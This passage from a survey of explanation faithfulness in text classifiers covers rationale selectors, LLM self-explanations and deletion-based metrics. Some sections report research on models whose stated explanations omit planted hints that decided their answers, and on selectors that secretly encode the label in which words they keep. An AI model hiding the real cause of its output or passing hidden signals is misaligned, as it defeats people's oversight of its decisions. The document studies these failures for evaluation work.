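1. Train an ordinary classifier on the full texts and score each word by its attention weight or gradient.
2. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring unbroken passage, up to a fixed share of the text.
3. Train a new classifier on the excerpts alone.

The word scores don't have to be faithful to the classifier in step 1, because nobody uses its predictions. They only decide what the final classifier reads. The best version of each method achieved these F1 scores:

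| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Topics of news articles | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Findings of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

Restricting the predictor to an excerpt reduces performance only slightly on long texts. The reduction is much larger on single sentences, which average 17 words, so a 20% excerpt contains only three or four.

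Jain and colleagues also asked people to classify texts from the excerpts. People got 92% of film reviews right with unbroken passages from FRESH, but they also got 84% right with random passages of the same length. On the reading comprehension task, the figures were 69% and 65%.

### Predicting from a single sentence

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, used one BERT model for both jobs. It classifies every sentence of a document separately, together with the claim or question at issue, and the most confident sentence provides both the label and the excerpt. During training, each sentence i has a loss l(i), which is high if the sentence leads to the wrong label, and a confidence c(i), which is its highest class score. The model minimises

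Σ w(i) l(i), where w(i) = e^(c(i)/τ) / Σ e^(c(j)/τ)

The weights sum to 1, so the model must give weight to at least one sentence. It reduces the total by making confident predictions from sentences that lead to the right label and uncertain predictions from the rest. The setting τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the sentence with the most confident prediction.

On a fact-checking task, this model was 90.1% accurate, compared with 90.2% for a BERT model that read the whole document. On film reviews, it was 60.6% accurate, compared with 90.1%. Reviewers usually mention both strengths and weaknesses, whereas the fact-checking documents contain evidence for only one side. When the model trains on a sentence of praise from a negative review, it learns to treat praise as negative.

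The questions in the reading comprehension data are meant to require several sentences, yet the single-sentence model scored 66.8%, almost as much as BERT's 67.7%. Since that model can't combine sentences, many of the questions must be answerable without combining them. BERT had an F1 of 93% on questions that all three single-sentence models answered correctly and 12% on those that none did, which suggests that it wasn't combining sentences much either.

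### What the excerpt guarantees

In all these designs, the predictor receives only the excerpt. This guarantee holds however complicated the predictor is, and no post hoc method can provide it for an ordinary transformer. But the selector receives the whole text. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why the selector chose an excerpt or how the predictor used it.

The excerpt can hide a shortcut in the selector. Suppose a selector has learned to keep "shine" when a sentence names a famous director and "dull" when it does not. For the Spielberg sentence, the predictor receives "shine" and outputs "positive". The display does not highlight "Spielberg", which is accurate for the predictor, but deleting the name would make the selector keep "dull" and change the answer. A protected characteristic could influence a decision in the same way without appearing in the excerpt.

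Training can even encourage such omissions. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove that a length penalty favors selectors that leave out information that only determines which other information matters. In their example of patients with chest pain, heart imaging best predicts the risk of death if the level of troponin, a marker of heart injury, is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if the level is normal. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which scan to pass on, then omit the result itself.

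Glockner and colleagues' model has a milder version of this problem. If one sentence supports "positive" with a confidence of 3.1 and another supports "negative" with 3.0, the display shows only the first, although rewording the second could reverse the prediction. Displaying the strongest sentence for each class would show readers how close the decision was.

The excerpt also doesn't show how the predictor used it. In *UNIREX*, Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022) tested a select-then-predict model that they had also trained to match human-marked evidence. People who were shown its highlights and asked which sentiment it had predicted were right only 41% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The highlights resembled the evidence a person would give for the correct label, but the model had often predicted the wrong one.

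### How a selector can pass on the answer

A selector can reveal the class to the predictor through its choice of which words to keep, even if those words are unrelated to the class. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes a selector that identifies the class from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the class is negative and only the last if it is positive. A predictor that learns this code can classify every text correctly from that one word. The excerpt is short, unbroken and sufficient for a correct prediction, so it satisfies Lei and colleagues' objective almost perfectly. The selector could equally keep a full stop for one class and a comma for the other.

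Jethani and colleagues prove that the objective favours such codes. If the input fully determines the class and has at least as many features as there are classes, the best solution under a length penalty keeps at most one feature. In their experiment with handwritten digits, an existing method called L2X identified 96.0% of the digits from one pixel per image. To check whether those pixels contained real evidence, they trained an evaluator on randomly selected pixels, so that the choice of pixels revealed nothing about the digit. Given the pixels L2X had selected, the evaluator was right 11.4% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

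*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* compared how well classifiers predicted the sentiment of short beer reviews from the selected words and from the leftover words. A classifier that read the full reviews was 87.1% accurate.

| How the words were chosen | Accuracy from excerpt | Accuracy from leftovers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.3% | 83.1% |
| Lei and colleagues' selector | 81.4% | 74.6% |
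| Selector that first predicts the label | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for informative leftovers | 85.3% | 73.6% |

The selector that predicted the label before choosing an excerpt left out more information about the label than random selection did, yet its excerpts were almost as useful to the predictor as the full text. This is hard to explain unless the selector's choice of words was a code for the label. High accuracy from the left-out text alone wouldn't prove that, because a review may contain the same evidence twice. For a review comparing the beer to swamp water, a selector of this kind kept a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no".

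### Attempts to stop it

The penalty in the table's last row comes from a third network, which tries to predict the class from the words the selector leaves out. The selector is penalized unless this network does clearly worse than the predictor. On the swamp-water review, the full model kept "pretty gross" and "no lacing". The penalty lowered the accuracy from the left-out words by 12 points, to 73.6%, and the predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. But 73.6% is still far above the 51.3% that a classifier achieved with no words to read, so a good deal of evidence remained outside the eight-word excerpts.

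Jethani and colleagues designed a method, REAL-X, to prevent the code. It trains the predictor only on random selections, so the predictor cannot learn what the selector's choices mean, and the selector has to find features that are informative in themselves. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, and the evaluator scored 86.7% on its selections. These experiments used images and synthetic data, so the size of the improvement may be different for text. *FR* (2022) instead makes the selector and predictor share the network that represents the words. It argues that, with ideal training, the predictor could not tell one uninformative excerpt from another.

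FRESH does not train its selector on the predictor's success, so training does not push the selector to encode the label in its selections. However, the predictor still trains on those selections and could learn any accidental link between them and the label. Jethani and colleagues raise this objection to a test that retrains a model on selected inputs, and it applies equally to FRESH. It does not apply to Glockner and colleagues' model, because that model assigns a sentence the same label whether or not it selects that sentence.

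The evaluator can detect a code made of commas, but not cherry-picking. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) constructed excerpts from film reviews by choosing words statistically associated with a model's predicted label, using no other information about the model. The evaluator was still 83.7% accurate on the ten-word excerpts, high enough to pass the test. A selector that classifies a mixed review as positive and forwards only the praise would also pass, and its excerpts would look fine to most readers.

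### Training for several goals at once

UNIREX, the framework that Chan and colleagues propose, gives up the restriction on what the predictor reads. The classifier sees the full text, while an extractor scores the words. Training minimises

L = L(task) + α₁ L(comp) + α₂ L(suff) + α₃ L(plaus)

L(task) penalises wrong labels, and L(plaus) penalises differences between the extractor's scores and human-marked evidence. The other two terms use common measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The α settings determine how much each goal counts.

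On sentences from film reviews, Chan and colleagues obtained these results:

| Goals besides accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (highlights from integrated gradients) | 0.119 | 0.258 | 93.8% |
| Plausibility | 0.142 | 0.255 | 94.9% |
| Faithfulness | 0.292 | 0.171 | 93.0% |
| Both | 0.319 | 0.167 | 93.8% |

Training for both plausibility and faithfulness lowered accuracy by about one point compared with training for plausibility alone. Across all five datasets, models trained only for plausibility had the most human-like highlights and the best accuracy, but the worst faithfulness. Models trained for both came close on plausibility and accuracy and had moderate faithfulness. Select-then-predict models scored well on faithfulness but poorly on accuracy. Giving the extractor a larger output network made its highlights slightly more human-like but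 worsened sufficiency from 0.113 to 0.154.

UNIREX improves faithfulness mainly by changing the classifier. When the extractor is a separate network, it learns only from human-marked evidence, and the classifier learns to depend on whatever the extractor highlights. When Chan and colleagues replaced the extractor's scores with random numbers in one test, comprehensiveness still reached 0.171, higher than integrated gradients achieved on an ordinary model, though sufficiency was worse. Training the classifier to depend on the highlights is a legitimate way to make an explanation true. But the classifier trains on the same measures later used to evaluate it, so it may partly be learning how to respond to texts with missing words. Because the classifier reads the whole text, UNIREX also can't guarantee that an unhighlighted word had no effect.

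The highlights can also be faithful even when the classifier performs poorly. Chan and colleagues applied a model trained on film reviews to hate speech without further training. Its F1 was about 10%, but its highlights scored 0.167 on comprehensiveness and 0.115 on sufficiency.

### Scaling up to a language model

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters from the developer Guide Labs. The model can trace a piece of its output to words in the input, to human-readable concepts and to training data. Its architecture and training objective were designed for this purpose, unlike those of a model that is only prompted to explain itself.

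Steerling-8B is trained to fill in masked words, so a mask means that there is no information at that position. Masked text therefore resembles its training data, whereas the mangled copies that LIME gives an ordinary classifier are unlike the text that classifier was trained on. Just before the output, Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts with labels from a library of more than 33,000. The output score is an exact sum of contributions from this layer, including a residual for whatever the named concepts don't capture.

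The sum is exact only from the concepts to the prediction. The network computes the concepts from all the words together, so a word's score reflects the effect of masking that word. As with occlusion, the score can miss redundant evidence.

Madsen and colleagues trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power and found that the concept layer imposed a small penalty that stayed fixed as scale increased. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. These results are good evidence against the assumption that interpretability must impose a larger penalty as models grow. They are weaker evidence about highlighted words, because a model can identify concepts well and still combine the words behind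 them in ways that highlighting cannot show.

### Evidence added by a separate component

Some systems output a label and an excerpt, as a select-then-predict classifier does, but do not predict the label from the excerpt alone. *Beyond Risk Prediction* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that assigns a social media post one of four suicide-risk levels (Indicator, Ideation, Behavior or Attempt) and lists phrases from the post as evidence. One set of models predicts the level from the post. Another model selects the evidence from phrases around words associated with suicide. This selection does not affect the predicted level, so the risk models may have relied on something other than the listed phrases.

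If the predicted level is Indicator, the lowest level, the system then deletes any phrases it has found and reports "none" so that the two outputs agree. It leaves the phrases unchanged at the other levels. An Indicator label therefore always looks consistent with the reported evidence, whatever the post contains.

Hu and colleagues also removed 23 Indicator posts with marked evidence from the data before splitting it into training and test sets for the evidence component. The component's test score of 0.76 therefore doesn't cover posts whose human labels broke the rule.

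They recognise that the rule can suppress valid evidence. In cross-validation on 1,635 posts, the system labelled 550 as Indicator, and 37 of those belonged at a higher level. In those 37 cases, a reviewer would see a low risk level and an empty evidence list that seemed to confirm it, even if the evidence model had found a phrase that revealed the mistake.

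## Language models that point to their own evidence

A general language model can classify a text without being trained for the task. A developer writes an instruction, called a prompt, that asks for a label and the words that decided it. The interface then colours the words the model lists wherever it finds them in the text. This method is now common because it needs no access to the model's internals and costs little more than asking for the label alone. Researchers call the output a self-explanation, and it can be a list of words, a score for every word or a few sentences of prose.

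### A second prediction

A language model generates its output one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from everything that comes before: the prompt, the text to classify and its own output so far. If the prompt asks for the label first, the model makes two predictions in turn:

P(label | prompt, text), then P(words | prompt, text, label)

The model predicts the label first and the list of words second. After "A dull plot, yet Spielberg makes it shine" and the label "positive", the word "shine" is a likely continuation because people usually cite words like it to justify a positive label. It would be just as likely if the director's name had produced the label. The network can use internal states from computing the label when it generates the list, so the list may be accurate. But the procedure doesn't force it to use them, whereas SS3 has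 to add up the numbers it displays.

Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, asked ChatGPT to score every word of a film review from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) and then classify the review. One reviewer wrote that it is "never a good sign" when the star spends the whole film in a coma. ChatGPT gave "good" 0.8, "sign" 0.6, "never" −0.5 and "coma" −0.7. Its scores for the whole sentence add up to +2.3, but it correctly labelled the review negative. A linear classifier with those weights would have labelled it positive. An interface that coloured positive words green would show a mostly green sentence labelled negative.

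### Before the label or after it

When the label comes first, the listed words cannot have influenced it. When the words come first, they become part of the input for the label and can influence it, but the model may also use unlisted words because its input still includes the full text. A developer could prevent this, as select-then-predict classifiers do, by sending only the listed words back in a separate request for a label. The choice of words could then still encode the label or leave out evidence against it.

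The order in which the model gives its label and scores can also change the colours. One review praised a film for its "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier". ChatGPT scored "conflicted" at −0.5 when it gave the scores first and at 0.8 when it gave the label "positive" first. The label was the same both times, but the word would be red in one display and green in the other. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the order may not be the only cause.

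Asking for an explanation can change the classifier itself. Huang and colleagues measured ChatGPT's accuracy on 100 sentences from film reviews with five prompts:

| What the prompt asked for | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% |
| Label, then the most important words | 83% |
| The most important words, then label | 80% |

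With 100 sentences, a gap of a few points could be chance, but accuracy was lower with all four prompts that included a request for an explanation than with the one that didn't. Accuracy fell even when the label came first, because the request was already in the model's input. A developer who tests the classifier with one prompt and then adds a request for evidence has to test it again.

For written explanations, it matters a great deal whether the model writes them before or after its answer. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about short passages. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. Over 1,204 pairs of questions, step-by-step reasoning written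 before the first answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 percentage points, compared with only 3 to 4.5 points for explanations written after it.

However, much of that benefit remained when the reasoning was used to predict other models' answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of Llama 3's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the question that would help anyone predict a competent answer.

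### Self-chosen words under deletion tests

Huang and colleagues used deletion tests to compare ChatGPT's own word scores with occlusion and LIME. These are the results for the prompt that asked for the label first:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Label changed after deleting the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% |
| LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% |
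| ChatGPT's own scores | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% |

On the first two measures, ChatGPT's scores were about as good as LIME's and took much less computation to produce. LIME needed an average of 183 altered copies per sentence, which took about 20 minutes. Yet the three methods largely disagreed about which words mattered.

The near-tie is weak evidence that the self-chosen words are faithful, because the tests were not sensitive enough to show which method picks the best words. Huang and colleagues could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used a confidence figure that the model wrote in its output. That figure often stayed the same when they deleted a single word.

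Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested two sizes of Tulu 2, an open language model. The model labelled a social media post positive or negative and named the one word that mattered most. The researchers then blacked out that word and had the model classify the post again in a fresh session. For comparison, they found the most influential word by occlusion, which means blacking out one word at a time.

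| Model | Label changed without the self-chosen word | Label changed without the word found by blacking out |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2, 7 billion parameters | 12.4% | 34.2% |
| Tulu 2, 13 billion parameters | 13.4% | 30.4% |

With only two labels, the word found by blacking out should change the label whenever any single word can. The words the models chose therefore changed the label less than half as often as they could have. In the remaining two-thirds of posts, no single word could change the label, so the models' choices there can't be faulted for not changing it.

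Brandl and Eberle (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on film reviews, news articles that might describe forced labour, and claims about climate change. The words the models chose included evidence that mattered to their predictions, while gradient-based attributions tended to emphasise structural and formatting tokens. Such tokens may affect a model, but readers learn little about the text from seeing them highlighted. On the first two tasks, Brandl and Eberle asked for the words only when the model had classified the text correctly, so those results don't cover wrong labels, where a reviewer most needs accurate evidence.

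### Evidence for and against the label

Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared a language model's explanations with the words that a transparent classifier would use. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 25,000 film reviews, 7,458 news items and 70,000 short descriptions of things such as albums and companies, and explained each label in prose. Patil also trained linear classifiers on the same datasets. For each text, the linear classifier's weights identified up to five words that most supported its predicted class and up to five that most contradicted it. Patil then counted how many of these words appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanation. With logistic regression as the reference, the averages were:

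| Texts | DeepSeek-R1's label | Supporting words mentioned | Contradicting words mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short descriptions | right | 51.5% | 12.0% |
| Short descriptions | wrong | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| News items | right | 53.4% | 15.4% |
| News items | wrong | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Film reviews | right | 27.7% | 13.0% |
| Film reviews | wrong | 21.2% | 19.8% |

On every dataset, explanations of wrong labels mentioned fewer supporting words and more contradicting ones than explanations of correct labels. Patil calls this "support-contra asymmetry" and also found it with a second type of linear classifier. Patil thinks explanations of wrong labels more often mention misleading cues.

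A simpler reading of the asymmetry is that DeepSeek-R1 may mention evidence for whatever label it outputs, right or wrong. "Supporting" and "contradicting" refer to the class that the linear classifier predicted, which may differ from DeepSeek-R1's label. If the linear classifier labels the Spielberg sentence positive, "dull" counts as contradicting. But if DeepSeek-R1 labels the sentence negative and mentions "dull", it has given evidence for its own answer. If this reading is correct, an explanation of a wrong label could look as well supported as an explanation of a right one.

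Patil also checked whether these words affect DeepSeek-R1 by removing them from the news items. Accuracy was 84.8% without the supporting words, 85.4% without randomly chosen words and 87.7% without the contradicting words. The model evidently responds to some of the same words as the linear classifier, though the supporting ones had a tiny effect. This doesn't establish that the words in any particular explanation drove the prediction it explains, and Patil says the method measures agreement with outside evidence rather than faithfulness.

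### Checking explanations inside the network

Activation patching looks for the causes of an output in the network's internal states. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, used it to compare the causes of an answer with the causes of its explanation. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal states.
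2. Run it on an altered input, in which a few swapped words change the correct answer.
3. Repeat the second run with one saved state put back, for one word position at one layer, and record how much of the original output's probability returns.

Repeating the third step for other positions and layers produces a map of where the output came from. Yeo and colleagues made one map for the answer and one for the explanation, then calculated their cosine similarity. A score of 1 means the same states mattered in the same proportions, and 0 means the patterns were unrelated.

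They tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, each with and without the extra training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. They used 100 examples for each of three reasoning tasks. On commonsense questions, the chat versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters scored 0.25, 0.39 and 0.37, while the versions without chat training scored 0.13, 0.18 and 0.34.

Yeo and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how plausible the explanations were, on criteria such as clarity and detail. Plausibility and faithfulness were positively correlated on the two tasks they examined, but they urge caution because their sample was small. The chat models also tended to score high on both, possibly because chat training improves both qualities. If so, the correlation would not mean that the more convincing of two explanations from the same model is the more faithful one.

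A high score doesn't guarantee that the explanation is true, either. In one example, a Gemma 2 model read a sentence about two girls decorating a Christmas tree in a room with blue curtains, and had to decide whether the curtains were red. It correctly answered no, but explained that the sentence gave no information about the colour of the curtains. The explanation still scored 0.74. Patching can establish that the same words influenced the answer and the explanation, but not whether the explanation describes their role correctly.

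### What fluent explanations leave out

Other researchers have planted a cue that they know will influence the answer, then checked whether the explanation mentions it. According to Doi and colleagues, a typical cue is a remark in the prompt such as "I think the answer is (A)". *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two such studies. Turpin and colleagues found that language models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their step-by-step reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that more recent reasoning models also rarely mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

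These findings are compatible with the positive correlation in the patching study, because an explanation can depend on most of the same words as the answer and still omit the one influence that decided the answer. For a judge or a moderator, that omission may matter more than good agreement on average.

Highlighting adds its own limitation because the interface colours only the text being classified. Even if the list of influential words were perfectly accurate, the highlights could not show the influence of a remark in the prompt, the developer's instructions or any worked examples.

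### Larger and newer models

Larger models do better on some tests. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten open models to make a minimal edit to a text that would change their own label, then had each model classify its edited text. On film reviews, the share of edits that changed the label rose from 3.0% for Llama with 1 billion parameters to 82.4% with 70 billion, and from 16.6% for Qwen with 1.5 billion to 94.0% with 72 billion.

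A model's success on this test depends on its skill at the task as well as its knowledge of its own decisions. In the paper's illustration, the model turns a review that calls a film dull and predictable into one that calls it engaging and enjoyable. Almost any sentiment classifier would change its label in response, so a model could write this edit without knowing what had determined its original label.

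Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models for the decisive words first, then letting them edit only those words. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, a larger share of edits fell on evidence marked by people than with the basic prompt. But the edits were not reliably more faithful, since the success rate rose in only 11 of the 20 combinations and fell on both tasks for the three largest Qwen models.

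The broadest evidence on recent commercial models comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Each model judged a described case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the similar case, with and without the explanation. The main measure is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

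gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 30%, because errors fall from 20% to 14%. All 18 models had gains between 11% and 37%. The gain grew steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among the commercial ones, and extra reasoning helped little. Mayne and colleagues suggest that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of ability.

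Explanations from the best models could still mislead. Mayne and colleagues counted cases where all five predictors gave the wrong answer after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, but Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters also had a low rate, 6.2%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

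They also replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell slightly, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. It fell in all five families, which suggests that a model's own explanations contain some information about its decisions that another model's explanations lack. But most of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation.

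Larger models explain themselves more faithfully than very small ones, but the evidence does not show that each new generation improves on the last. The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, and Mayne and colleagues tested prose explanations rather than lists of words to highlight. A developer who wants to highlight the words a current model lists would have to test those lists directly.

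### Training for consistent explanations

Developers can train a model to give better self-explanations, but they first need examples of faithful ones. Doi and colleagues used the words they had found by blacking out, and trained Tulu 2 to name them. The version with 13 billion parameters gave these results:

| Task | Label changed without the named word, before → after training | Accuracy, before → after training |
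|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of posts | 14.0% → 25.5% | 71.2% → 78.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 17.7% → 29.9% | 81.4% → 65.3% |
| News topics | 18.5% → 28.1% | 81.5% → 59.7% |

The named words became more decisive on all three tasks. Training on posts alone also helped on the other two, by 7.2 and 4.4 percentage points. The trained models lost a lot of accuracy on the last two tasks, although Doi and colleagues describe the change as not significant. A less reliable classifier may also change its label more easily, which would inflate the measured improvement. The result for posts is more convincing because accuracy rose there.

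*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* trains models to write prose explanations that depend on the same input words as their answers. The researchers collected about 428,000 explanations from two Llama models, covering 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. They ranked the words of each question by their effect on the answer and again by their effect on the explanation, then compared the two rankings. For the larger model on commonsense questions, the average correlation using LIME scores was only 0.18. The correlation was not consistently higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

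For each question, the researchers then took the best- and worst-aligned of five explanations and trained the model to prefer the best. The average correlation rose to 0.21, and accuracy hardly changed. Training on the best explanations alone lowered the correlation to 0.11. The improvement largely disappeared when a different attribution method provided the scores, so a model trained this way is consistent with LIME rather than faithful in general. Human plausibility ratings barely changed, from 2.92 to 2.88 out of 3, so readers would be unlikely to notice whether a model had received this training.

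Another approach is to compute an attribution first and have a language model put it into words, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the self-explanation. Part of Sun's thesis takes this approach, using highlights to guide written explanations. Putting the attribution into words can lose information, though. In Hong and Roth's work, predictions of the models' answers improved by 10 to 17 percentage points when the most influential sentence was inserted into a fixed template, but by about 2 when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own fluent sentence from the attribution.

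## Testing whether the highlighted words drove the prediction

If the highlighted words drove a prediction, removing them should change it. Researchers have run this test on the words that ChatGPT and Tulu 2 listed, and it can be run on any classifier that can process an altered text. But removing the highlighted words can favour different highlights from a test that keeps only those words, and a classifier may react to the gaps in a text rather than to the missing evidence. Some researchers therefore plant evidence in the training data, so that they know the right highlights in advance.

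### Removing the highlighted words, or keeping only them

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed comprehensiveness and sufficiency, the two measures that UNIREX uses in training. With p as the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text, they are:

comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(highlighted words only)

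Higher is better for comprehensiveness and lower is better for sufficiency, a confusing name because a low score means that the words do suffice.

For the Spielberg sentence, which the linear classifier labels positive with a probability of 0.75, the results are:

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
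| "Spielberg" | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.82 | −0.07 |
| "shine" | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| both | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.91 | −0.16 |

The shortcut, "Spielberg", scores better than "shine" on both measures, as expected given its larger weight. Its sufficiency is negative because the model is more confident when the name appears without "dull".

Highlighting both words improves both scores. Longer highlights often improve them, so a fair comparison needs highlights of equal length. When a method scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues keep as many of the top-scoring words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. They also report scores averaged over highlights of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

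The two measures disagree about the classifier with redundant cues, in which either A or B is enough for a high probability and C adds only 0.05:

| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A is a far better highlight than C by sufficiency, but C is slightly better by comprehensiveness, because B keeps the probability high when A is missing. Someone who checked only comprehensiveness would conclude that the model ignores A. A word the model really ignored would also have a comprehensiveness of 0, but its sufficiency would be 0.85, since the model outputs 0.10 when none of its three cues is present. A developer who finds low comprehensiveness should therefore check sufficiency before deciding that the highlight is wrong.

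### Testing the sizes of the scores

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency test a set of words and ignore how strongly the display coloured each one. Yeh and others proposed a measure called infidelity in 2019 that tests the numbers themselves. In the notation of Shanklin and colleagues, it is

infidelity = E[ (φ·I − (s(x) − s(x − I)))² ]

Here x is the input, s is the model's output, φ is the attribution and I is a random change to the input. If the change removes some words, φ·I is the sum of their scores, which is the fall in output that the attribution predicts. The measure is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual falls over many changes, so lower values are better.

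The weights of the linear classifier have an infidelity of 0 if s is the raw score, because deleting "Spielberg" lowers that score by exactly 1.5. If s is the probability, the same deletion lowers it by 0.35, and the infidelity of the weights, averaged over deletions of each of the eight words, is also 0.35. The colours are identical in both cases, so an infidelity figure means little unless the developer states which output it is for.

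The result also depends on which changes the developer tries. For the text containing A, B and C, occlusion gives scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, while Shapley values are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.05:

| Changes tried | Infidelity of occlusion | Infidelity of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one word at a time | 0 | 0.107 |
| Removing every combination of one, two or three words | 0.183 | 0.091 |

Occlusion scores perfectly when the test removes only one word at a time, because it computes its own scores from those same removals. When the test also removes A and B together, Shapley values do better. Infidelity is therefore a family of tests, and a developer can change which method scores best by choosing different removals.

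### When the measures pick different winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of these three measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four inputs and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compare three attributions, using the two highest-scoring inputs as the highlight:

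| Attribution | Highlighted inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | first and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution does best on each measure. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each input on its own, but it comes last on the other two measures because its top two inputs alone give a score of only 1. The model isn't unusual, since adding an input never lowers its score.

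The results from DeYoung and colleagues give some idea of how often the choice of measure changes the ranking of methods in practice, which a constructed example can't show. They used attention weights, gradients and LIME to score the words in seven datasets. On every dataset, the same method came first on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency, and on six of the seven it was LIME. Gradients beat attention on comprehensiveness on all seven, but attention beat gradients on sufficiency on five, though only by 0.015 or less.

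Shanklin and colleagues argue that better measurement would not remove such disagreements. They break eight published measures into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The developer has to justify each choice by the explanation's purpose.

Their test case is the notice that American lenders send to refused applicants. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to divide the score difference between the refused applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors, then listing the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues give an example where this fails. A short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries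 add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the omitted factors would lower the log-odds by 4. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the notice.

Ranking factors by removing one at a time doesn't always solve the problem. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with A and B, removing one changes nothing. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law and purpose of these notices support some choices but don't settle others. They favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified, because that shows where the application fell short. The bank's illustration used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor. They find reasons on both sides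 for how to treat effects that depend on two factors together.

This account convincingly explains why one universal test of faithfulness is unlikely. A developer could abuse the lack of a universal test by running several tests and reporting the most flattering one. Stating what the highlights are supposed to mean, and choosing the measure before seeing any results, would make that harder.

### Texts with holes in them

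All three measures use the model's output on text with words removed, so they share LIME's problem with unnatural text. A large fall in probability could mean that the highlight contained the evidence, or that the altered text was too strange for the model to process properly.

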